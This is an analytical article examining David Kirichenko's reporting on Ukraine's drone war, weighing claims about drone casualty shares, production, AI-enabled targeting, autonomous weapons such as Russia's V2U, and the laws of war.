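# David Kirichenko on Ukraine's drone war and AI-enabled battlefield autonomy

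## Who is David Kirichenko, and how does he say drones came to dominate the war?

David Kirichenko is a Ukrainian-American freelance reporter and an associate research fellow at the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank. He covers the war in Ukraine, which Russia widened into a full-scale invasion in February 2022. He focuses on its drones, which are uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, most of them steered remotely by a soldier. He publishes with policy institutes such as the Atlantic Council, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) and Australia's Lowy Institute, in military and legal journals, and in the Ukrainian and British press. He also writes for UNITED24 Media, an outlet tied to the Ukrainian state's fund-raising platform.

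Kirichenko's central claim is that drones have replaced tanks and artillery as the dominant weapon of the war. When the invasion began, drones played a supporting role. Four years later, he wrote in *Ukrainian drones are cutting Russian logistics and reshaping the battlefield* (2026), they cause the vast majority of casualties.

Kirichenko wrote two articles with Samuel Bendett in early 2025, one for the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) and one for the Modern War Institute. Both institutes are at the US military academy at West Point. Bendett, whom International Policy Digest calls a leading analyst of Russian military technology, adds Russian officials, experts and military journals as sources, which Kirichenko's own reporting mostly lacks.

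### Reporting from inside the drone units

Kirichenko reports on the Ukrainian army and also supplies it. He wrote in *Asia Times* that in August 2023 he asked a charity in Dnipro what soldiers needed most, sought money from friends and family, and took bags of drones and Starlink terminals through Krakow airport to units at the front. He still regularly delivers supplies to military units, according to *New frontline report from David Kirichenko* (2026), a notice from Harvard's Ukrainian Research Institute. The institute invites readers to support this work by donating to Dzyga's Paw, a charity he also cites in his articles as an example of how volunteers equip the army.

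In 2024 he spent nearly a week with a drone unit in the embattled town of Chasiv Yar, at one point 1.5 kilometres from Russian lines. In the summer of 2025 he joined the drone battalion of the 110th Mechanized Brigade. He described that stay first for the British broadcaster LBC (Kirichenko, in *From the frontline*) and then at greater length in *Inside Ukraine's Kill Zone, Where Drones Hunt Everything That Moves* (2026). Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, put him in touch with the battalion's commander. She is also one of his authorities on ground robots and cheap targeting software. He is open about all of this, writing, "I have skin in the game."

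Kirichenko's longer articles mix interviews with press reports. *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (2024), published in the legal journal *Lawfare*, quotes pilots and commanders, some by full name and some only by a call sign such as "Lexus". A manager at the manufacturer TAF Drones and an official of Brave1, the government's defence-technology accelerator, tell him where the technology is heading, and he takes much of the rest from Reuters and American newspapers. His reporting is good evidence of how crews work and what frightens them, but much weaker evidence of how the war as a whole is going, since nearly everyone he meets at the front is Ukrainian, the pilots want more drones and the manufacturers want orders.

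Kirichenko presents one unit's casualty claim with varying certainty. In CEPA's *Ukraine's Nerds Join Rambos to Repel Russia*, written after he visited Chasiv Yar, he attributes it to the commander Heorhii Volkov, who told him that his 150-strong unit, Yasni Ochi ("Clear Eyes"), had killed or wounded 1,500 Russian soldiers in six months and lost one of its own. In *Lawfare* he writes that the unit "reportedly" did so, and in Small Wars Journal's *Affordable Drones and Civilian Supply Chains are Transforming Warfare* (2024) he states the same total as fact. His 2025 stay with the 110th suggests that such totals may be rough, because he watched operators detonate a drone near a motorcyclist without being able to confirm that they had hurt anyone. The pilot wrote a number in a notebook after each strike, but Kirichenko did not ask for the total.

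### What the drones do

The FPV ("first-person view") drone is the characteristic weapon of the war. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and usually flies it straight into the target, though some FPVs drop explosives instead. An FPV costs a few hundred dollars. The Mavic, a hobby quadcopter from the Chinese firm DJI, mostly does reconnaissance, hovering over the front and streaming video to the crews. Larger drones such as the Vampire bomb Russian positions at night. Fibre-optic drones unspool a thin cable as they fly, so radio jamming cannot cut the link, and crews on both sides leave them waiting beside supply roads.

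These drones still work alongside artillery. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th, told Kirichenko that an FPV needs seven to ten minutes to reach its target, during which a man on foot can change direction five times. A shell lands in under a minute once someone has located the target. So a Mavic finds the Russians, artillery fires first, and FPVs pursue anyone who has to be chased into a treeline or cellar. The Mavic also guides the FPV pilot, who might otherwise see only trees.

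### From borrowed quadcopters to millions a year

Volkov ran a digital agency before the war. Days after the invasion, he called a former colleague who had filmed a commercial for him with a drone and asked him to bring the drone to help patrol the streets of Dnipro. Volkov later told Kirichenko for CEPA that in those first months his crews flew consumer Mavics with a few spare batteries, saved the footage on memory cards and sometimes carried the cards to a computer. Volunteers elsewhere streamed drone video to commanders over Google Meet.

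Ukrainian units relied on donated drones for a long time. In August 2023, nearly all the units Kirichenko visited told him that every drone they had came from volunteers and foundations. They also used them up quickly. A lieutenant in the 47th Brigade said his men lost 94 of 100 donated drones in two weeks. As late as February 2024, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, Pavlo Kurylenko, said that volunteers and the units themselves supplied 90% of FPVs.

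Kirichenko says a shortage of shells made drones indispensable. Ukrainian officials said in March 2023 that the army needed 20,000 shells a day. Supply peaked at 9,000 a day and had mostly dwindled to 2,000 by late 2024, he wrote in Small Wars Journal. Soldiers of the 110th told him that the army rapidly scaled up its use of drones after the battle for Avdiivka in 2024, when American aid had stopped. Bohdan said Ukraine would not have had to rely on drones so heavily if it had had more artillery.

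That makes drones a substitute for artillery, and perhaps a poor one. Kirichenko quotes the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, who argues that even large numbers of small drones cannot match the power or volume of artillery fire. He replies that drone units were holding whole stretches of the front, as at Chasiv Yar. This doesn't really answer her point, because a pilot in the unit there told him that the Russians, with enough glide bombs, eventually forced it to retreat.

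Meanwhile, the state took over more of the drone supply. Its best-known programme, the "Army of Drones", began with crowdfunding by UNITED24 and, according to RANE's *Drones are redefining asymmetric warfare* (2025), grew into a national scheme for buying and making drones. Michigan Public (2023) reported that private groups with government backing had trained 10,000 drone pilots in a year and planned to train another 10,000 within six months.

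Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister who promoted that expansion, also called on civilians to join the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group that floods Russian websites and networks with so many requests that they stop working. In *Ukraine's volunteer hacker army is pioneering a new era of cyber warfare*, Kirichenko puts its membership at several hundred thousand at its peak in 2022 and repeats the group's own estimate that it had cost Russia over $1 billion. His main source is the group's spokesman, "Ted", who told Kirichenko (2025) that the tools require no advanced knowledge. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations has complained that the group spreads disinformation, which Kirichenko takes as a sign that the Kremlin has noticed it. In *Ukraine Volunteer IT Army Confronts Tech, Legal Challenges*, he recommends the model to small democracies such as Taiwan. Analysts at the Center for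 Strategic and International Studies warn in *The IT Army of Ukraine* that thousands of people now have these easy-to-use attack tools and could turn them to worse purposes, and that the law on foreign volunteers is unclear.

Kirichenko and Bendett give the official figures in their Lieber Institute article. Ukraine aimed to make one million drones in 2024 and had raised the target to two million by March. In October, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the capacity to make up to four million a year. That figure is what factories could build with enough funding, not the number they delivered. The Defence Ministry said in April 2026 that Ukraine had made more than four million drones in 2025 and planned to make over seven million in 2026, as Wall (2026) reported in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*. By July, Zelensky was speaking of a capacity of ten million, with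 plans to double it, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*, though the headline presents that capacity as production. The independent analysts in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* expect five or six million for 2026, at least five times Ukraine's initial target for 2024.

### How much of the fighting do drones do?

Kirichenko uses two kinds of figure that are easy to confuse. One is Volkov's estimate of drones' share of strikes, and the other is the share of casualties they cause, which Kirichenko (2025) gave in an essay for the US Army War College. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, and Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him* (2026) offer points of comparison.

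| Source | Drones' share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Volkov, to CEPA | about 10%, rising to about 70% in two years | strikes |
| Kirichenko, December 2024 | up to 90% | Ukrainian wounded reaching a medical point in the battle for Chasiv Yar |
| Kirichenko, October 2025 | 70–80% | battlefield casualties |
| OSW, October 2025 | 70–80% | Russian killed and wounded |
| OSW, October 2025 | nearly 85% | Russian targets destroyed |
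| Zelensky, in Euromaidan Press | 96% | Russian killed and severely wounded, March 2026 |

A strike is an attack, whether or not it hurts anyone. Bohdan estimates that disabling a tank with a cage and a jammer takes six to eight drones, which counts as six to eight strikes and possibly no casualties. One shell that lands among men in the open is a single strike and may wound several. A rise in drones' share of strikes from 10% to 70% means that crews launch many more drones for every shell they fire, which is roughly what one would expect in a shell shortage. It doesn't show which weapon kills the most people. Volkov also commands a drone unit that specialises in hitting supply vehicles 20 to 30 kilometres behind the line, and other sectors may be quite different.

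The casualty figures also have problems. The Chasiv Yar figure covers only wounded men who lived long enough to reach help. Zelensky's 96% attributes roughly 34,000 Russian losses to drones and 1,363 to artillery and everything else, but it is Ukraine's own count for one month. Kirichenko also wrote for LBC that drone units make up 2% of Ukraine's personnel and account for a third of enemy casualties, which is hard to reconcile with 70–80% unless the 2% leaves out many drone crews.

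Still, the trend is surely real. Roman Kusiv, a Ukrainian medical commander, says in The Economist's *Engines of war* that drones cause more than half of injuries, up from 25% at the end of 2023. If he means the men his own medics treat, he has little reason to overstate the effect of Ukrainian drones. In the same article, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, cautions that drones lead the count partly because Ukraine is short of guns and charges. The article adds that drones and artillery often work together, as when an FPV drone stops a vehicle and shellfire kills the infantry who climb out. Those deaths can't be cleanly divided between the two weapons in a percentage.

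### Robots on the ground

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of machines and no infantry. Ground robots with machine guns went in alongside FPV drones. Kirichenko treats the attack as a milestone, the first of its kind, but he and Bendett point out in their Modern War Institute article that it took many people to steer the machines remotely.

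He then reported on large-scale trials in which testers ran more than 70 Ukrainian-made ground robots under jamming and far from their controllers. Most did better than expected, he wrote. His figures for how many robots the army planned to field in 2025 vary. *Ukraine's robotic army is bringing the fight to Russia*, in the Kyiv Independent, gives the goal as more than 200 in one paragraph and tens of thousands in another. *From drone wall to robot shield*, published by the Lowy Institute later that year, puts it at 15,000 or more.

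Use of the robots has since grown greatly, mostly for transport. Ukrainian forces completed more than 66,000 supply and evacuation missions with them in the first half of 2026 (Bidochko, 2026, *Drones Robots and New Cost of War*), and in some formations robots make up to 90% of frontline supply runs. Kirichenko reports in *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* that commanders increasingly want them to shoot, blow themselves up or draw fire as decoys. In *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, he argues that robots save lives but are no "miracle cure" for the army's shortage of men.

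The robots matter so much because drones have made the roads so dangerous. In his War College essay, Kirichenko described "Drone Line", a Defence Ministry project to create an unmanned "kill zone" 15 kilometres deep in which no Russian could move unseen, with ambitions to reach 40. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kill Zone* (2026), the analysts Rob Lee and Dmytro Putiata put the zone's depth at 15, 20 or more kilometres, up from a couple. In RBC-Ukraine's *Millions of drones a year* (2026), a deputy defence minister names 100 kilometres as the next goal. But Ukrainian infantry still hold positions inside the supposedly unmanned zone, and Russian drones make it as deadly for them as it is for the Russians. A Russian drone killed "Drunya", the driver from the 110th, some months after he brought Kirichenko out of the zone.

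### From the Black Sea to Benghazi

Ukraine had no comparable stalemate at sea. Kirichenko and Bendett write that its naval drones, mostly small uncrewed boats carrying explosives, destroyed "several Russian warships" in the Black Sea. A stronger claim is that they sank or damaged up to a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The National Interest's *The Russian Navy Is Sinking Fast in Ukraine* traces that fraction to the Ukrainian armed forces, who told CNN in February 2024 that Ukraine had disabled a third of the fleet but did not say that naval drones had done it all. Axe (2025), in *Ukraine rolled back Crimea's air defenses*, also gives a figure of about a third, out of some three dozen warships, but he includes the cruiser *Moskva*, which two anti-ship missiles hit in April 2022.

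Ukraine's security service, the SBU, says its Sea Baby naval drones have struck 11 Russian ships and forced the fleet to start moving its headquarters from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk in late 2023. The ships struck did not necessarily sink. When Ukraine announced an underwater drone attack on a submarine at Novorossiysk in December 2025, Russia denied any damage, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine* (2025).

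The latest case, which is harder to dispute, came on 22 November 2026, when naval drones hit the Russian corvette *Merkury* in the Libyan port of Benghazi. Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026) reported deaths among both Russians and Libyans, and Höller's *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port* (2026) reported Zelensky's confirmation that Ukraine was responsible. Satellite photographs in Altman and Rogoway's *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (2026) show the ship capsized with only its bow above water. Altman and Rogoway also relay an Associated Press report, which they could not confirm, that the drones came from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Ukraine is now a drone superpower* that the sinking underlines Ukraine's place as a world leader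 in drone warfare. The attack extended the reach of naval drones far beyond the Black Sea, but the corvette was moored and could not dodge, and the Associated Press reported that the defenders stopped at least four drones before two got through.

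## Why does he expect drones to become autonomous, and how far have they got?

Kirichenko expects drones to become autonomous mainly because the enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. When pilots change frequency, the enemy starts jamming the new one. Controlling a drone through a cable avoids jamming but has its own drawbacks, so the remaining option is software that can fly the drone without a link. He also argues that Ukraine is short of soldiers, and that one operator could direct many drones if software did most of the flying.

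### From jamming to software

Electronic warfare, or jamming, disrupts the radio or satellite signals that connect a drone to its pilot or tell it where it is. In *Lawfare*, Kirichenko explains that Russian jammers broadcast on the frequencies Ukrainian pilots use, at much higher power, so the drone stops receiving commands and the pilot loses the video feed. Some soldiers lose the signal within a mile. When Russia opened a new offensive near Kharkiv in May 2024, one Ukrainian brigade lost all its video feeds. Dmytro Lysenko, a pilot who later died at the front, told Kirichenko that crews at Avdiivka sometimes flew their drones more than eight kilometres around the battlefield to avoid the jammers.

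Pilots can respond with "frequency hopping", switching quickly between channels so that anyone jamming them has to guess the next one. Kirichenko says this can fail too, because algorithms can predict the pattern of hops. Russia has tried a different link for the Shahed, the long-range attack drone it launches at Ukrainian cities. Kirichenko and Bendett wrote for the Lieber Institute that newer Shaheds use Ukraine's mobile phone network to help them navigate.

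Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem. Russia was fielding them by 2024 and used them to retake most of the land Ukraine had seized in Kursk, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a September 2025 article with Kirichenko's photographs. But the cable's weight leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

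This explains the interest in software that lets a drone follow its target by camera and steer itself, since jamming the pilot's signal in the last stretch of the flight then achieves nothing. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar describes one case where this should work well. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the report. Russian troops often protect a valuable vehicle with a small jammer that covers 200 to 300 metres around it. A drone that locks on to the vehicle from outside that area can keep flying towards it despite the jamming.

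Other jammers cover long stretches of the front. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) includes a 2024 complaint from the head of a Ukrainian drone firm that the Russians had put their jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, so his drones struggled to keep a connection from launch. Software for the final approach is useless to a pilot who can't get the drone close enough to choose a target. Against that kind of jamming, the drone would also have to navigate and perhaps find the target by itself, which would take far more than the cheap add-ons Kirichenko mostly writes about.

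Easing the shortage of soldiers also requires automating more than the final approach. A pilot whose software takes over for the last few hundred metres still has to fly every drone to the target area, one after another. Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, told Kirichenko that people can hardly manage 10 to 20 drones at once without automation, while AI could handle hundreds. The more immediate benefit is faster training. An instructor told Bondar that soldiers can learn the automated functions in hours or even minutes, while ordinary FPV flying takes long practice. Kirichenko acknowledges that people would still have to launch and repair the drones, quoting the military analyst Michael Kofman.

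### What counts as autonomous

Kirichenko uses "AI-enabled" and "autonomous" for at least four different things, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The most common form of autonomy is last-mile targeting. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the software then tracks that patch of the picture and steers the drone into the target. "Lexus", the pilot Kirichenko quotes in *Lawfare*, said volunteer engineers had added this kind of AI to his unit's drones for $100 to $200 each. By October 2025 Kirichenko was citing Lyuba Shipovich, the head of Dignitas, for a price as low as 1,000 hryvnias, or about $25. The two figures may describe different products, so the price may not have fallen that far within a year. Makarchuk, the AI chief of Brave1, still put a simple system at about $150 in September 2025.

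Cheap versions had already put some soldiers off AI guidance. Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company Twist Robotics makes such systems, said Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024. He said another company then sold units do-it-yourself kits without training, the kits performed badly, and soldiers had lost interest by June. Sakharchuk was describing a competitor, but Euromaidan Press also reports that few soldiers who had paid for such upgrades and seen them perform badly wanted to keep paying.

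Machine target recognition goes further, since the software itself picks out objects in the video and labels them as, say, a truck or a tank. A person may still decide whether to attack. The software needs a lot of training data, and Kirichenko emphasises Ukraine's supply. A non-profit called OCHI has collected two million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022. But someone has to sort the footage and label what it shows before a model can learn from it. The Insider's *General AI* reported in August 2026 that Ukraine's Defence Ministry was offering companies around five million labelled frames from its own archive. At 25 frames a second, that is about 56 hours of video. Frames from many different scenes teach a model more than 56 continuous hours would, but the labelled set is still a much smaller resource than the figure of two million hours suggests.

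Drones in a swarm use software to divide tasks among themselves with little human input. Kirichenko's main example is again Swarmer, whose system lets each drone plan its own actions and anticipate what the others will do. By September 2025 Ukrainian forces had used it on more than a hundred missions, and the drones could decide which of them struck first and adapt if one failed. He also cites an anonymous Ukrainian official who told Reuters that some long-range attacks on Russia involve up to 20 drones, with some heading for the target and others distracting the air defences under human oversight.

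An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Kirichenko and Bendett mention that Ukraine claimed in 2023 that it was already using such drones, but they give no details of a strike.

These are easy to conflate, and Kirichenko sometimes does. In his War College essay he describes a no man's land full of "semi-autonomous drones programmed to seek and destroy anything that moves", though people were flying nearly all of them at the time. He also writes there that AI targeting helped Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers in their weakest spots during Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields. But Shipovich told Euromaidan Press that the AI mainly kept the drones stable and supported their operators, and that it wasn't "making decisions about targets".

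### How a projection became a result

The 80% hit rate Kirichenko cites for FPV drones with AI began as a forecast. In December 2024 he reported Makarchuk's view that most units were hitting their targets 30–50% of the time, and inexperienced pilots as little as 10%. Makarchuk projected that AI could raise the rate to around 80%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* also said the drones could reach 80% "if successful".

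Two months later, Kirichenko and Bendett wrote that, on the "latest estimates", AI *had* increased the strike rate from 30–50% to around 80%. In October 2025 Kirichenko wrote that AI had "already boosted" Ukraine's accuracy by that amount. All three articles give the same figures, and neither of the later ones describes a trial that might have confirmed the forecast. Makarchuk himself said in September 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Drones with AI could still have been doing well if there were few of them, but it is hard to see how Ukraine's overall accuracy had doubled.

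The difference matters because it determines how many drones a unit would save. A unit needs an average of 2.5 drones per hit at a 40% hit rate and 1.25 at 80%. Suppose an FPV costs $400 and the add-on $150. Each hit then costs $1,000 without the software and about $690 with it, if the rate does double. If the rate rises only to 50%, each hit costs $1,100, which is more than without the software. The hit rate has to reach 55% for the software to pay for itself, which helps explain why some pilots preferred to buy another drone.

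Bondar offers the closest thing to independent support. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures rest on agreement among several interviewees from different military organisations and companies, who use or sell the systems, rather than on a count of launches and hits. Her starting rate is also lower than Makarchuk's. Operators told her that most missions with small, cheap FPVs succeed 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots manage only 30–50%, the range he gave for most units. The software might therefore help novices far more than experts, whose success rate it would roughly double. United24 Media, citing the British outlet Forces News, reported in 2026 that AI makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, but that figure doesn't come from a trial either.

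A proper test would have similar crews attack similar targets with and without the software, and would count every drone they launched. Counting every launch matters because, if half the drones never get close enough to lock on, an 80% success rate after lock-on means success in only 40% of launches. A hit also may not destroy the target. Bondar found that the systems would probably hit a tank but might miss its vulnerable parts.

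Kirichenko's own reporting from the Khartiia Brigade gives a much less favourable picture of the technology than his 80% figure. Heorhii Volkov, the drone commander he had met at Chasiv Yar, told him for a CEPA article that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes the metallic glint of a puddle for a vehicle. Crews therefore recheck its automatic target locks. Kirichenko adds that simpler fibre-optic drones continued to dominate the battlefield while everyone waited for the AI to improve.

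He opens that article with a successful strike, in which an AI-equipped drone with a weak signal stays locked on a Russian vehicle and dives. Euromaidan Press describes what looks like the same strike and adds that the crew switched the AI on only after the first hit. Volkov said it was most useful once a target was already burning and clearly visible. Used this way, the AI helps finish off a vehicle that a human pilot has already found and hit, which is useful but hardly the same as doubling the hit rate. Bohdan, the pilot from the 110th Brigade, had also tried AI targeting and called it "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly.

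### What the armies were using by 2025

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. It distinguished machine vision, which lets a drone follow a target using a stored image, from AI that chooses the target. Both armies had trouble even with machine vision. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then veers off at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones instead.

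Official purchases also suggest a small start. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, out of nearly two million, or about one in 200. It is less clear how good they were. Bondar reports that software could recognise targets from an average of one kilometre in combat, but a manufacturer cited by the institute said FPV cameras couldn't recognise them at 500 metres. Perhaps Bondar heard about the best products and the manufacturer was describing ordinary ones.

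Russia soon put the simplest kind of AI into wide use. CSIS reports that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya, a cheap winged drone, include software that follows a target the operator has already chosen. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025. The software tracks an object by its movement and contrast with the background, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. The spread of this software is good evidence for Kirichenko's prediction that jamming would push armies towards last-mile targeting, but it doesn't show how often the Molniya hits its target.

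The V2U, a Russian attack drone already used in combat, is a much bigger step. CSIS judges that it is probably fully autonomous. Specialists who examined V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 found modems that an operator could have used to stay in contact. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment, but they carried cameras and enough computing power to recognise objects. Nobody could have approved a target during the flight, so either the drone chose one itself or it attacked something its crew had selected before launch. CSIS favours the first explanation because of how the drones behaved. It also says Russia keeps developing them despite civilian casualties.

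The drones' behaviour is weaker evidence of autonomy than their missing modems. V2Us have flown in groups of six or seven with coloured markings on their wings, and CSIS infers that they may recognise one another by sight. CSIS also reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. It treats this as a group decision by the drones, but the V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

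### The evidence from 2026

Experts still disagreed about whether autonomous weapons existed. In spring 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and concluded that no drone yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, said automatic decision-making was "still missing". But "Walrus", who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said in the same article that both sides had the capability but didn't use it widely. Part of the dispute is surely about reliability. A drone that selects its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if it often selects the wrong ones and no sensible commander would depend on it.

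The Hornet, a drone that former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company makes for Ukraine, has software that looks for details such as the black number plates of Russian military vehicles. It ranks the targets and offers them to an operator, who only has to confirm one. The Insider reports, without giving a source, that the Hornet selects a target and attacks by itself if it loses its connection. If that is right, jamming is enough to turn a drone that needs human approval into an autonomous one, as one would expect from Kirichenko's argument.

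Axe (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones with AI targeting have been striking supply convoys relentlessly since the spring, up to around 150 miles behind the front. He thinks they may prove decisive. Such strikes on convoys would be progress, because Shipovich had said the year before that AI worked best against fixed targets such as radars. But an analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's stronger position more to better coordination between drones, infantry and artillery than to AI.

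By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using an autonomous drone from the company The Fourth Law, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). "Autonomous" may not mean fully autonomous here, since the company had earlier told Bondar that last-mile guidance was the first of five steps to full autonomy. One soldier, more impressed than Bohdan was, told Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), of Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, that the AI marks targets a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. But an officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press in spring 2026 that AI regularly missed targets human pilots could spot, even after training on plenty of footage of Russian tanks.

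Drones that escape jamming can still be countered in other ways. After Operation Spiderweb, Stepanenko said, the Russians put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft so that recognition software might fail to match them to its stored images. Snow can have a similar effect if the training footage lacks it. Kirichenko quotes a warning that simple tricks can defeat advanced weapons, but he also repeats a Russian blogger's claim that AI will make camouflage nearly impossible. The painted bombers suggest that camouflage is still of some use.

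### Two forecasts

In February 2025, Kirichenko and Bendett wrote that Ukraine should unveil "real" AI-powered drone swarms that year. They quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, who was more cautious and thought the first real uses might come, though not on a massive scale. Fedorov was about right, as Swarmer's drones shared out tasks on missions but flew in small groups, and deployment was still limited that September. Bondar didn't count Ukraine's early experiments as true swarms, because the drones could not yet communicate, decide and adapt together. Russia's V2U may have come closer, but its coordination is unproven. The Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted swarms since 2021 without any confirmed use in combat.

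The other forecast came from a pilot at Chasiv Yar, who told Kirichenko in 2024 that heavy armour might soon be unable to get within 10 kilometres of the front because autonomous drones would patrol the sky and destroy it. In Volkov's sector near Kharkiv, armoured columns later rarely came closer than six or seven kilometres. This was somewhat short of the pilot's figure, and autonomy was probably not the cause. Volkov's crews were rechecking what the AI found, and fibre-optic drones with human pilots dominated the fighting. Armour had also begun to disappear from parts of the front earlier, since enough human pilots with cheap drones could keep tanks away without AI. It played little role in the battle for Velyka Novosilka, where Captain Ivan Sekach of the 110th Brigade saw ten drones set a tank alight almost as soon as it moved near the front.

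## What does he say about human control and the laws of war?

Kirichenko thinks Ukraine must automate its drones to survive, but he fears that doing so will harm civilians. He wants people to stay involved in choosing targets, doubts that states will ban autonomous weapons, and expects practices developed in Ukraine to spread to other wars.

### The "race to the bottom"

Kirichenko makes his most pessimistic argument in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025). It can be set out in steps:

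1. Drones cause most of the casualties, so a soldier whom a drone can see and identify is in great danger.
2. Russian soldiers therefore hide what they are, by attacking in civilian cars, civilian clothes or Ukrainian uniforms.
3. Targeting software can't reliably tell these soldiers from civilians.
4. Ukraine, whose enemy breaks the rules with impunity, loosens its own.
5. Drones therefore hit more civilians, wounded men and even friendly troops, and other armies copy the methods.

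The first step is well supported, and Kirichenko has evidence for the disguises in the second. Ihor, a pilot in the 23rd Mechanized Brigade, told him that Russians had attacked his unit's positions in Ukrainian uniforms. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, wrote in April 2025 that the Russians often send scouts, some of them unarmed, into towns in civilian clothes. Ukrainian media have published pictures of assaults in civilian vehicles.

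"Lexus", the National Guard pilot, predicted in 2023 that Russian soldiers would use civilian vehicles to escape drones, but it is less clear that drones are the reason they did. In their Lieber Institute article, Kirichenko and Bendett link the civilian cars to a lack of armoured vehicles on parts of the front. The vehicles in the pictures also carried anti-drone defences, which would make them harder to mistake for civilian cars.

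The best testimony for the third step comes from Illia, a soldier in the 13th National Guard Brigade. He called automated guidance "awesome", but said he had seen it lock on to a target "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". He was probably describing last-mile targeting, in which case the pilot could have spared the vehicle by not marking it. Illia doesn't say whether the drone hit it. The problem is much worse without a pilot, as may be the case with Russia's V2U.

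The fourth step is the weakest, because the argument depends on both armies lowering their standards and Kirichenko has good evidence for only Russia. He writes that Ukraine has changed its drone training so that crews treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats, but he names no document, official or soldier as his source. Illia said that Ukraine must "respond accordingly" when Russia violates the norms of war, but that is one man's opinion. Kirichenko also quotes Kateryna Bondar, who said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force. This suggests that Ukraine had few special rules to loosen.

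Kirichenko also predicts that commanders will face growing pressure to send wounded men forward as decoys. Drone footage shows Russian soldiers returning to combat on crutches. But he attributes this to a shortage of men, rigid quotas and false casualty reports, which could all produce the same result without AI.

Kirichenko and Bendett write that Russia uses drones to hunt civilians in Kherson, in what people have called a "human safari", and that residents suspect Russian pilots of practising on them. They speculate that Russia may also be training AI models this way, but offer no evidence. A pilot with a live camera feed can usually see that he is chasing a civilian, so human control protects people only if the pilot is trying to obey the law.

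### What the law already requires

In AI Frontiers, Kirichenko concludes that international law contains "no real framework" for autonomous weapons. Three months earlier, he and Bendett had called international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight, a "durable framework" for constraining these weapons, though they noted that it had no binding rules specific to them.

The earlier statement is right. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025, affirms that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The resolution isn't binding, but the underlying treaties are, including the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties.

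The central rule is distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett describe several related duties in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). An army must try to verify its targets, presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, and take constant care to spare civilians. It must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Under the Protocol, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians.

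The Protocol also requires a state to review any new weapon it develops or acquires and determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For a drone that chooses its own targets, reviewers would want to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a military truck, including in snow or smoke. They might allow it over trenches in an area that civilians left long ago but forbid it over an inhabited village.

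Such a review works better for a missile that stays the same for years than for a drone with a $100 add-on from volunteer engineers. If the engineers update the software every few weeks, the drone may fly with a version the reviewers never tested. Kirichenko and Bendett say that earlier debates about restricting autonomy largely considered military-grade weapons and overlooked drones that volunteers build from Chinese parts.

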